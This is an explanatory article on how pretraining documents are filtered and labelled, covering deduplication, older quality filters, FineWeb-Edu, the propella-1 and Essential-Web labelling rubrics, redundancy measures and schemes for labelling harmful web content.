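# Labelling pretraining documents with a small language model to filter for safety, personal data and quality

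## Why documents are labelled before pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks or training on human feedback, start from the pretrained model. The choice of pretraining text therefore matters a great deal, and developers have to make it for billions of documents, more than any person could read.

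Labelling is a recent way to make that choice. A small language model, called the annotator, reads every document and labels whether the text is harmful, whether it identifies private individuals, how well written it is, and how much a reader could learn from it. Each thing the annotator labels, such as content safety or educational value, is called a property. The developers then keep, drop or repeat documents according to the labels. The method grew out of cruder filters that needed less compute, and out of dissatisfaction with the most successful of them.

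### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from the web. Some companies run their own crawlers, but many developers start with pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected public web pages since 2007. According to Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and datasets, the April 2024 crawl contained 2.7 billion pages. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) pooled every crawl from before 2023 into a dataset of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens.

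Developers add other sources to the web pages, such as PDFs and synthetic text written by other language models. The sources differ a good deal. In *propella-1*, a report on a family of small annotators, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) found that 21.4% of documents in a German PDF collection had excellent writing and presentation, compared with 2.4% in a collection of German web pages.

Raw crawl data needs several steps of preparation. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented theirs in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which describes how they built FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They tested each step with ablations, training small models that differed only in their data and comparing the models' scores on standard tests.

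A web page arrives as HTML, so a program first has to extract the main text from the menus, cookie notices and footers around it. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text versions, but Penedo and colleagues found that these contained too much boilerplate, and that models trained on the output of a more careful extractor scored higher. Li and colleagues found that the same change raised scores on their core set of tests by at least 2.5 points.

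A small classifier then estimates which language each page is in, and FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. FineWeb also removes pages from a list of known adult sites, using only their web addresses.

Deduplication removes copied text. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) reported in *CCNet* that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a single crawl. They removed these paragraphs before identifying languages, because English cookie warnings on foreign pages misled the language classifier. FineWeb finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, passes the runs through 112 hash functions (which turn text into numbers), and keeps the smallest number from each function. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number for a given function is *s*, the similarity of their sets of five-word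 runs. FineWeb arranges the 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability that two documents count as duplicates is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 56% if they are 70% similar and 98.8% if they are 85% similar.

More deduplication did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. For a crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the remaining tenth and another on text that had been removed, and the model trained on the removed text was better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that appear in many crawls are apparently more likely to be worth reading, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, accordingly treats the number of duplicates as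 a weak sign of quality. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues eventually deduplicated each crawl separately.

Quality filtering comes last, although some simple filters run earlier. FineWeb held 36 trillion tokens after language identification and a first set of rules, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion after further rules.

### The older filters

Hand-written rules are the oldest filters and need the least compute. C4, a widely used dataset from 2019, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark and drops any page that contains a curly bracket. Such rules catch menus and broken pages, but they check layout rather than content, so a well-punctuated page of false medical advice passes. They can also remove good text. The punctuation rule alone removes about 30% of all tokens, and for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues replaced it with a looser rule that removes about 10%. They also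 warn that their filters have probably left little program code in the dataset.

C4 also dropped every page that contained any word from a blocklist of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined 100,000 of the dropped pages and clustered them by topic. Only 31% of the pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters held medical, scientific, legal and political text. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. These percentages are estimates, because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, but the gap is too wide for small assignment errors to explain. The blocklist also misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all.

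Wenzek and colleagues introduced a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

so a text whose every token the model finds probable has a low perplexity. They trained a simple model on Wikipedia, computed the perplexity of each web page, and divided the pages of each language into three equal parts. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the best third. But blog comments in a spoken style and forums full of specialist jargon landed in the worst third, because their vocabulary is unlike Wikipedia's, and Wenzek and colleagues decided against deleting anything on this score. Perplexity has the opposite fault too: as Idahl and colleagues point out, fluent nonsense scores well.

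To build a fast text classifier, developers collect documents they consider good and train a lightweight program, often fastText, to distinguish them from random web pages. They then score the whole corpus and keep the pages that most resemble the good documents. Li and colleagues compared many ways of filtering with models, and a classifier of this kind, which used single words and pairs of adjacent words, performed best.

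A quality classifier's scores depend on the examples it learns from. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended on Reddit as good examples. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that the resulting filter gave higher scores to text by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, although the factors in its analysis explained only a small part of the variation in scores. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), Li and colleagues used synthetic instructions with responses and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as good examples for their classifier. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at pages with surprising scores and suggests that this classifier marks down news articles because they are not in question-and-answer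 form. The paper promotes a rival filter and relies on selected cases, but its explanation fits how the classifier was built.

### FineWeb-Edu

In 2024 Penedo and colleagues asked a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to grade 460,000 random pages from FineWeb for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Developers of the Llama 3 and Phi-3 models had already used this approach on private data.

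The grades followed a rubric, a set of written instructions that defines a property and its permitted values. In this rubric, the grade is a sum of points. A page earns one point if it gives some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It reaches three if it is coherent and suitable for school use, and five if it is outstanding for teaching at primary school and contains nothing non-educational. Penedo and colleagues aimed the rubric at young pupils so that the large model would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

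Grading all of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would have cost too much, so they trained a small annotator to reproduce the grades. Training a small model on a large model's outputs is called distillation, and the large model is called the teacher model. The annotator combined an existing 110-million-parameter model, which turns a passage of up to 512 tokens into a list of numbers, with a linear regression that turns those numbers into a grade. They trained it on 410,000 of the graded pages.

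To filter with such grades, developers choose a threshold, the label value at which they keep or remove a document. Penedo and colleagues kept every page graded 3 or higher. At a given threshold, an annotator's precision is the share of the documents it flags that truly have the property, and its recall is the share of the documents with the property that it flags. If a batch contains 100 educational pages, and an annotator flags 80 pages of which 60 are educational, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 67% here. FineWeb-Edu's annotator reached an F1 of 82% on the remaining 50,000 pages. A page counted as educational if Llama had graded it 3 or higher, so this score measures agreement with the teacher model, which can itself be wrong.

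Running the annotator over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The threshold removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens, which Hugging Face released as FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion of those tokens. It scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC.

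The filter also had drawbacks. Hugging Face found that thresholds above 3 further raised scores on knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. It also released a version with a threshold of 2, which kept 5.4 trillion tokens and still performed well. The filter shifted the subject matter towards education, history and politics and away from business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better but informal writing much worse. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on a sample of African American tweets, and from 99 to 192 on a sample of white users' tweets.

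### The case against a single score

Later filters followed FineWeb-Edu's design, and criticisms of it concern that design more than the particular dataset. One criticism is that a single score mixes different qualities. FineWeb-Edu's rubric rewards a page for its topic, coherence, style and suitability for children, and the total does not show which of these the page had. Idahl and colleagues give the example of legal analysis, which may be carefully reasoned and still get a low grade because it was not written to teach. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, add that a developer with only a total score cannot select, say, pages with deep reasoning on subjects that do not go out of date. The filter also discards pages below the threshold without recording what was wrong with them.

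Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone changes the score. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's annotator rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and roughly 6 to 7% of the pages crossed the threshold of 3. Some of that rise is legitimate, because the rubric explicitly rewards clear organisation, which a rewrite can supply. But a developer who wants informative pages cannot tell from the score whether a page is informative or only well organised.

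The teacher model is part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also gave 100 pages and the same rubric to human raters, who graded them on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. These were the pages whose grades changed most after rewriting, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages.

The other complaint is that a page can score well and still contain content a developer would want to remove, such as advertising, personal data or stale facts. Idahl and colleagues checked Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset of web pages sorted into five quality tiers by a combination of classifiers. They labelled 10,000 pages from each tier and found that even the highest tier contained pure marketing pages and pages with very little information. The labels come from their own annotator, which also makes mistakes.

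FineWeb masks e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, which have recognisable patterns, but those patterns do not match a private person's name next to a home address. An educational grade does not detect such personal data, and it does not measure harm. FineWeb's safety filtering works on web addresses, and Penedo and colleagues state that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain in the dataset.

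Varshney and colleagues at Amazon worked with a corpus divided into 200 buckets of documents with similar quality scores. Even the top bucket contained text that goes out of date, such as news. Models trained only on the documents in that bucket whose content does not date did better than models trained on the whole bucket. This suggests that the quality score did not fully capture timeliness, though outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the corpus is private.

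Developers have responded by asking for several labels at once. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores documents from 0 to 3 on each of nine properties, including writing, knowledge, reasoning and safety. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes the usual extraction, language identification and deduplication, followed by fine-tuned models that score each page on factual accuracy, information density, safety and several other properties. With separate labels, a chemistry tutorial surrounded by advertisements gets a high score for educational value and a poor one for commercial content, and the developer can decide whether to keep it.

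## Choosing the properties and writing the rubric

An annotator's developers first have to choose the properties it will label and define the values each property can take. The definitions must be precise enough that two careful readers would usually give the same page the same labels. Idahl and colleagues at the company ellamind published the full rubric for propella-1, their family of annotators. The rubric defines 18 properties in about 8,000 words.

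### The 18 properties of propella-1

The properties fall into six groups. Core content covers a document's completeness, its length, the share of it that is real content rather than menus, and a one-sentence description. Classification covers the type of text, the business sector and the kind of technical material. Quality and value covers writing quality, information density, educational value and reasoning. Audience and purpose covers the intended readers, commercial bias and how quickly the content goes out of date. The fifth group covers safety and personal data, and the sixth covers regions and countries.

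Eleven of the properties are ordered scales. One of these, content safety, has five values that run from safe to illegal. The other ten have these values:

| Property | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Content integrity | complete, mostly complete, fragment, severely degraded |
| Content ratio | complete content, mostly content, mixed content, mostly navigation, minimal content |
| Content length | substantial, moderate, brief, minimal |
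| Content quality | excellent, good, adequate, poor, unacceptable |
| Information density | dense, adequate, moderate, thin, empty |
| Educational value | high, moderate, basic, minimal, none |
| Reasoning indicators | analytical, explanatory, basic reasoning, minimal, none |
| Audience level | expert, advanced, general, beginner, youth, children |
| Commercial bias | none, minimal, moderate, heavy, pure marketing |
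| Time-sensitivity | evergreen, slowly changing, regularly updating, time-sensitive |

A few of these scales have numerical boundaries. A document is "mostly content" if 70 to 89% of it is meaningful text, and its length is "moderate" if that text is between 500 and 2,000 words long. The others rely on descriptions. For example, content of "good" quality is grammatical and well organised, with at most one or two typos per section.

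Five properties can take several values at once. Content type has 18 values, including news report, legal document and source code. A research paper with a step-by-step method, for example, counts as both analytical and procedural. Business sector has 37 values, technical content has seven, regional relevance has 14, and country relevance takes any standard country name. Personal data is a yes/no label. The remaining property is a free-text field that describes the document neutrally in one sentence of fewer than 100 characters.

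### Three design rules

Idahl and colleagues followed three rules. The first is that every property should make a concrete filter possible. A developer can use commercial bias to remove marketing, time-sensitivity to prefer reference material over old news, and business sector to collect text for a model that will be used in a field such as insurance. This rule keeps the list short by excluding properties that are merely interesting, which would still take computing time on every document.

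The second rule is that properties should complement one another, not repeat the same information. Several definitions serve mainly to keep similar properties distinct. Content integrity, for instance, ignores menus, so an intact article surrounded by links and advertisements is labelled "complete" for integrity and "mixed content" for ratio. Content quality, however, overlaps with information density because its definition includes the substantive value of the text as well as the writing.

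Under the third rule, annotators choose from a fixed list of values, each with a written definition. If they could describe a document's reasoning in their own words, one might write "rigorous" and another "well argued", and a filter could not determine whether the two meant the same thing. With a fixed list, a program can reject any label that is not on it and count the rest.

The team spent about two weeks on the rubric. They began with a large set of candidate properties, merged those that overlapped and dropped those that did not support their own filter, which left 17. Trial rounds of labelling then exposed ambiguities in the definitions. The team added the one-sentence description late, as an exception to the first and third rules. It is meant to let English speakers look through datasets in languages they cannot read.

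### What the rubric contains

For most properties, the rubric gives each value a definition and an example, followed by advice on how to choose between neighbouring values. Educational value and reasoning, which are harder to judge, also have decision trees. To label educational value, an annotator works down a series of questions and stops at the first "yes":

1. Does the page have explicit learning goals or a syllabus? Its value is high.
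2. Does it give step-by-step instructions with examples or exercises? Its value is moderate.
3. Does it have explanatory sections intended to teach the basics? Its value is basic.
4. Does it have any minor instructional element? Its value is minimal.

A page that fails all four has no educational value. The tree for reasoning works the same way. A page is analytical if it contains a proof or an argument in several steps with intermediate claims. A page that explains how or why something happens is explanatory, and one with only simple logical connections has basic reasoning.

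Borderline examples clarify the boundaries between labels. A mathematical solution that gives only the final number has minimal reasoning, but the same solution with its intermediate equations has analytical reasoning. A blog post that explains a concept with analogies and one example has basic educational value, while a tutorial with tasks, checkpoints and solutions has high educational value.

The rubric also lists surface clues that suggest reasoning, which are words such as "because", "therefore" and "hence", and structures such as proof blocks and multi-step calculations. A page with five such words or two such structures in 1,000 tokens should be rated at least explanatory. A wordy sales page could easily contain five of the words, so the clues work better as a reason to read the page closely than as a test.

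propella-1 labels text in 57 languages, so some of its rules correct for assumptions based on English. Turkish and Finnish express in one word what English expresses in several, so annotators should expect lower word counts. For Japanese and Korean, they should check that the level of politeness suits the text. A text's language doesn't determine its region label. For example, an article in Spanish about Asian markets is labelled East Asia, not Latin America.

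Long documents may end with a marker showing that the developers' own software cut them off at an earlier processing step, and annotators should not lower the integrity label for that. The word counts for content length do not ensure consistent labels, because they are only guidelines. Annotators may shift them upwards for academic text and downwards for social media, so two 1,900-word documents can get different labels.

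### One page, 18 labels

Suppose a garage publishes a 900-word account of a van that kept stalling on warm days. The mechanic suspected the fuel pump, the ignition coil or the crankshaft position sensor. Fuel pressure stayed normal while the engine stalled, which ruled out the pump. A new coil made no difference. When she warmed the sensor with a heat gun, its signal disappeared. After she replaced the sensor, the van ran all afternoon.

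She explains each part in a few words and adds one tip on testing fuel pressure. The page gives the name and mobile number of the van's owner, has two typos, and ends with a line inviting readers to book a repair. Menus and links make up about 15% of the extracted text.

The page's educational value is labelled minimal. It has a tip, which is a minor instructional element, but it has no learning goals, records what one mechanic did rather than giving instructions, and has no section intended to teach the basics. Its short explanations don't qualify it as basic, because the rubric requires an intent to teach for that label.

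Reasoning is at the other end of its scale. A troubleshooting log with attempts and justifications is one of the rubric's borderline examples, and it counts as analytical if the chain of causes is explicit, as it is here.

The complete record looks like this:

```json
{
  "content_integrity": "complete",
  "content_ratio": "mostly_content",
  "content_length": "moderate",
  "one_sentence_description": "Case report tracing a van's stalling to a heat-sensitive crankshaft sensor.",
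  "content_type": ["analytical"],
  "business_sector": ["automotive_industry"],
  "technical_content": ["engineering"],
  "content_quality": "good",
  "information_density": "adequate",
  "educational_value": "minimal",
  "reasoning_indicators": "analytical",
  "audience_level": "general",
  "commercial_bias": "minimal",
  "time_sensitivity": "slowly_changing",
  "content_safety": "safe",
  "pii_presence": "contains_pii",
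  "regional_relevance": ["culturally_neutral"],
  "country_relevance": ["none"]
}
```

The format is JSON, a standard way of writing named fields that programs can read. This page contains a complete piece of reasoning from evidence, with hypotheses, tests and a conclusion, which is useful for teaching a model to reason. A filter on educational value alone would probably discard it, because it is not a lesson and has little to do with school subjects. With the full record, a developer can select the page for its reasoning and deal with the owner's details separately.

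Most of the labels follow easily from the definitions, but the one for commercial bias does not. The rubric defines "minimal" as a slight commercial context in an otherwise objective text, which fits this page, with its one line about bookings. But the rubric's examples of "moderate" bias include company blogs with useful information, and this page is one. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree, and their choice of label would determine whether a filter that removed everything from "moderate" upwards kept the page.

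### The Essential-Web taxonomy

Developers with other aims choose other properties. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) at Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web documents with a twelve-field taxonomy. They wanted researchers to be able to extract a specialised dataset, such as one on chemistry, with a short database query instead of training a new classifier for each subject.

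Subject matter therefore takes up three of the twelve fields. They record the subject at three levels of detail, using a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System, which many libraries use to arrange books. For example, 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Two other fields come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational objectives. One records the mental process a text demonstrates, from remembering to creating, and the other records the kind of knowledge, such as factual or procedural.

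Two more fields give the type of web page, one coarsely and one in finer detail. Three measure depth of reasoning, the education a reader needs, and technical correctness. The last two record faults in the text, such as leftover HTML or missing figures. Each field has a main label and can have a second if the document fits two.

Hojel and colleagues tested whether the labels could pick out a rare subject by compiling a list of 42 web addresses whose pages people had judged to be almost all mathematics. In a sample of 104.6 million documents, 16,199 came from those addresses. Selecting documents with subject code 51 found 98.0% of these while keeping only 0.5% of the sample. A simple fastText classifier had to keep 47.9% of the sample to find the same share. Pages from well-known mathematics sites may be easier to recognise than a proof on a personal blog, so recall on mathematics in general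 could be lower.

The two schemes have different gaps. Essential-Web has no field for personal data, information density or harm, although its page types include pornography and advertising. Its labels could place the van report under engineering and rate its reasoning highly, but none would show that the page contains a phone number. propella-1 has no detailed subject codes and no property for whether a text is correct. Its definition of poor quality mentions "questionable information", but a fluent, well-organised page full of errors could still get good labels on most of its scales.

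Rubrics also differ in how much they explain to the annotator. For the two Bloom fields, Hojel and colleagues gave their teacher model only the label names and relied on what it had already learned about Bloom's taxonomy. This shortens the prompt and works best for concepts that are common in the teacher's training data. However, if the teacher has learned a different definition from the one the developers intend, giving only the label names can't correct it.

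### Measuring redundancy

Idahl and colleagues removed overlapping properties by judgement and report no measurement of the overlap that remains. Hojel and colleagues measured overlap with normalised mutual information (NMI), which shows how much one label reveals about another. Alexander Wettig and colleagues had introduced this measure for web taxonomies earlier in 2025.

The calculation starts with entropy, the uncertainty about a document's label before anyone has looked at it. For a property *X* whose labels *x* occur with probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is

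H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*).

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the label for one property reduces the uncertainty about the label for another:

I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ].

If the two properties are independent, *p*(*x*,*y*) equals *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) for every pair of labels, each logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. Properties with many labels can share more information than properties with few, so Hojel and colleagues divide by the average of the two entropies:

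NMI(*X*,*Y*) = 2 I(*X*;*Y*) / (H(*X*) + H(*Y*)).

The result is 0 for independent properties and 1 for properties that duplicate each other exactly.

Values between the two are easy to misread. For example, two yes/no properties might each be true of half of 1,000 documents, with 400 documents having both, 400 having neither and 200 having just one. With logarithms to base 2, each entropy is 1 and the mutual information is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.28. The NMI is therefore only about 0.28, even though the two labels match on 80% of the documents.

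Essential-Web's average normalized mutual information (NMI) between pairs of fields was 0.079 on 2,017 random documents and 0.083 on 871 documents about science and technology. The average sensibly excludes the finer page types and the two broader subject levels, which overlap with other fields by design. But an average can still hide individual pairs that overlap a good deal.

Varshney and colleagues added two fields to Essential-Web, timeliness and cultural specificity, and published the normalised mutual information (NMI) for each pair of fields. Timeliness runs from highly time-sensitive text, such as stock prices, to completely evergreen text, such as mathematics. Cultural specificity runs from highly localised text, such as local government notices, to completely universal text. The highest NMI for timeliness was 0.21, with document type, and the highest for cultural specificity was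 0.11, with timeliness. Both are well below the 0.41 between the two existing Bloom fields.

Timeliness is linked to document type at the ends of the scale. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the tokens in highly time-sensitive text, and reference and educational pages made up 84.3% of those in completely evergreen text. Document type is a poor guide in the middle of the scale, where text that mixes the timely and the lasting was 35.9% news and 47.5% reference material, so removing all news would not have the same effect as filtering on timeliness. The two new fields also shared very little with the existing labels for reasoning, education and correctness, with every value below 0.05.

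These figures support the claim that both fields add information, with some reservations. In the yes/no example, labels with an NMI of 0.21 would match on about 76% of documents, so 0.21 is a modest overlap. Varshney and colleagues also divide by √(H(*X*) H(*Y*)) instead of the ordinary average. This never gives a lower value than Essential-Web's formula, so it does not make their new fields look less redundant, but it makes the two sets of figures hard to compare exactly.

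Two other features of the calculation could make the fields look more independent than they are. Varshney and colleagues computed the values on documents near the top of their quality ranking, where labels vary less than on the web as a whole. Their table of pairs also leaves out the subject codes. Subject may predict the new labels better than any field in the table, since mathematics is both evergreen and universal, for example, and local history is not universal.

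A low NMI does not prove that a property is useful. Labels assigned at random would have an NMI close to 0 with every other property. Annotation errors that are unrelated to one another also lower NMI, so a badly defined property can look independent. The training runs in which evergreen text produced better models are better evidence that timeliness is useful.

Developers also use simpler measures. For *CuraWeb*, a team at Meituan computed Pearson correlations between its quality scores and described the scores as highly independent, although some pairs had a correlation of 0.69. For two yes/no properties like those in the example, that correlation would mean that the labels matched on roughly 85% of documents. Such scores are far from independent, though keeping both may still help with unusual pages.

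### What a rubric cannot settle

Even a property that is well defined and distinct from the others can reflect a contestable view of what good text is. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric reflects "one team's design choices". A page needs sophisticated writing, varied sentences and a rich vocabulary to be rated excellent, while the examples of adequate quality include casual blogs, user reviews and simple guides. This puts a short, accurate repair note in plain English at a disadvantage. Another team could reasonably prefer plain writing, and more detailed definitions would not resolve that disagreement.

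The same standard may also not suit every kind of text. *Introspective X Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with written feedback about their data, used a general rubric that scores documents from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. For code, higher-rated data did not consistently give better results. The paper suggests the rubric probably "conflates conventionality with quality", because it favoured tidy boilerplate code. It adds that a broad rubric may still be good enough, since a model can learn to use whatever signal the labels carry.

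Another problem is that some ordered scales rank things that differ in kind. Propella-1's integrity scale places "severely degraded" below "fragment", but a fragment is a readable text with a part missing, while a degraded document has scrambled characters or broken formatting. A complete article with an encoding error on every line has a different kind of fault from half an article. Essential-Web avoids this problem by naming the fault, such as truncated text or leftover HTML, without ranking it. The content-safety scale likewise puts explicit sexual text and instructions for self-harm in a single ranking, although a developer might object to them for unrelated reasons.

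Audience level combines expertise with age. Its values descend from expert through general, beginner and youth to children, so an introductory accounting course for adults ranks above an olympiad problem set for gifted teenagers. A developer who set a threshold at "beginner" to remove children's stories would also lose the olympiad problems. Selecting values by name would not separate the olympiad problems from an easy school worksheet, because both may be labelled "youth". The developer would need another property, such as reasoning, to tell them apart.

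A "cannot tell" label can cause filtering errors when it is given a number on an ordered scale. Varshney and colleagues number their timeliness labels from 1, for highly time-sensitive, to 5, for completely evergreen, and use 6 for documents with too little context to judge. A filter that kept everything from 5 upwards would also keep the documents the annotator could not classify, so their filters require a value of exactly 5.

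## Labelling harmful content

A safety label records whether a document contains harmful or inappropriate text, and how serious the problem is. It covers the whole document and does not mark the passage that caused concern. Idahl and colleagues defined five values for propella-1:

| Value | Definition | Examples in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing concerning of any type; suitable for general audiences and workplaces | none given |
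| Mild concerns | Occasional mild profanity, or brief and appropriate mentions of sensitive topics | historical discussions of sensitive topics |
| NSFW ("not safe for work") | Explicit sexual content, graphic violence or disturbing descriptions | adult content, graphic medical descriptions |
| Harmful | Text that promotes dangerous activities or self-harm, attacks people with hate speech, or glorifies violence | self-harm content, dangerous how-to guides |
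| Illegal | Text that promotes clearly illegal activities or breaks the law in major jurisdictions | terrorist content, child exploitation |

The rubric adds short rules on context, intent and audience. Medical and educational texts may discuss sensitive topics, discussing harm differs from promoting it, and text that suits experts may be unsafe for the general public. The rubric provides decision trees for educational value and reasoning, but not for safety.

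These rules settle some borderline cases. A suicide-prevention page discusses self-harm without promoting it, so it is safe or mildly concerning, while a page that encourages self-harm is harmful. Other cases remain unclear. A surgeon's account of a severe burn is a medical discussion, but it also fits "graphic medical description", one of the examples for NSFW. A guide to card fraud fits both "harmful" and "illegal". What counts as illegal also depends on the country. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. The rule on audience is hard to apply to pretraining because the document's reader is a model that may later answer questions from anyone.

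### One scale or several

Idahl and colleagues treat safety as an ordered scale, so they count an annotator's error as worse the further its label is from the correct one. Mistaking erotica for hate speech therefore counts the same as mistaking a safe page for a mildly concerning one, because in both cases the label is off by one step.

The order causes no trouble for a developer who removes everything from NSFW upwards, but it does for one who wants to treat sexual text and instructions for self-harm differently. Selecting values by name partly solves this, since a developer can drop "harmful" pages and keep "NSFW" ones. But each document has only one value, so the label cannot record that a page is both explicit and hateful. "Harmful" also combines hate speech with self-harm and dangerous instructions, so a developer who wants to keep some hate speech to teach the model to recognise it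 cannot separate it from the rest.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme developed at Microsoft that labels five kinds of harm separately: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with that harm, Topical if it discusses the harm, and Toxic if it promotes or commits it. The scheme covers misinformation, which does not appear in propella-1's safety values. It does not distinguish degrees of severity, however, so a racist joke and a call for murder are both Toxic.

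Some developers still use coarser categories than either scheme. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new language model whose developers filtered out NSFW text as a single category and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

### Text about harm and text that does harm

Historians, doctors, reporters and anti-abuse charities write about harm, often in the same words as people who cause it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes this problem using philosophy's distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a stranger uses the word, while someone who reports the incident mentions it. People who argue against hate speech often have to mention it, and online they frequently leave out the quotation marks that would make this clear.

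Suppose a corpus contains three pages. The first is a clinic's guide to avoiding sexually transmitted infections. The second is a newspaper's trial report, which quotes the defendant's racist threats, including a slur. The third is a warm, encouraging forum post that urges teenagers to stop eating and hide it from their parents.

| Page | C4's blocklist | A typical toxicity classifier | propella-1's rubric |
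|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Removes it, because "sex" is on the list | Probably keeps it | Safe |
| Trial report | Removes it, because of the slur | Probably removes it, because the quoted threats score highly | Mild concerns |
| Forum post | Keeps it | Probably keeps it, because it contains no insults | Harmful |

A toxicity classifier is trained on short texts, often online comments, that people have rated for rudeness or hate. It uses more context than a blocklist, but it mostly detects hostile language. With a threshold at NSFW, applying the rubric correctly would keep the first two pages and remove the third, the reverse of what the blocklist does.

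Real filters make similar mistakes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. The classifier used for Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. None of the four filters flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

Mendu and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier with language models given written guidelines, using 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxicity, had a precision of 80% but found only 51% of the toxic pages. GPT-4o, using the guidelines, had a precision of 87% and found 79%. The researchers had refined the guidelines to do well on these pages, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones. Good results also depended on using a capable model, or at least the one the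 guidelines were written for. Given the same guidelines, the smaller Gemma 2 27B found only 23% of the toxic pages.

GPT-4o found 61% of the toxic pages in the hate and violence category, compared with 87% for sexual content. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them. They then trained HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter annotator, on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false alarms were also reports of this kind.

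Sometimes a text does not show what its readers intend. Mendu and colleagues give a page on how to vomit quickly and quietly as an example of toxic text about self-harm. Someone with food poisoning and someone with an eating disorder could both look for that page. Their example of acceptable text about crime is an introduction to ethical hacking, which also interests criminals. More detailed definitions would make labels for such pages more consistent, but a developer would still have to decide which readers matter more.

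### How common the labels are

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives shares of all pages, with the last three columns showing some of the kinds of harm within the toxic total:

| Dataset | Topical | Toxic | Sexual | Hate and violence | Self-inflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.4% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
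| C4 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| FineWeb | 10.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

FineWeb has nearly three pages that discuss harm for every toxic page, and a filter that could not tell them apart would delete both. The table also shows the effects of older filters. C4 has much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, as expected from its blocklist, but no less hate. FineWeb has a higher share of toxic text about self-harm than Common Crawl. Most such text concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, which a list of adult websites would not catch.

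The share of documents with safety concerns depends heavily on the source of the pages. Maximilian Idahl, who led the work on propella-1, also used it to label an archive of German university websites. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) found safety concerns in 0.1% of the archive's German documents, compared with about 4% in two general collections of German web pages and 0.5% in a collection of German PDFs. Measured in tokens, the share was 0.3% in the university web pages (0.2 billion of 64.5 billion) and 8.6% in FineWeb2, one of the general collections (32.8 billion of 381.5 billion). The team had applied no safety filter, so the low figure most plausibly reflects what universities publish.

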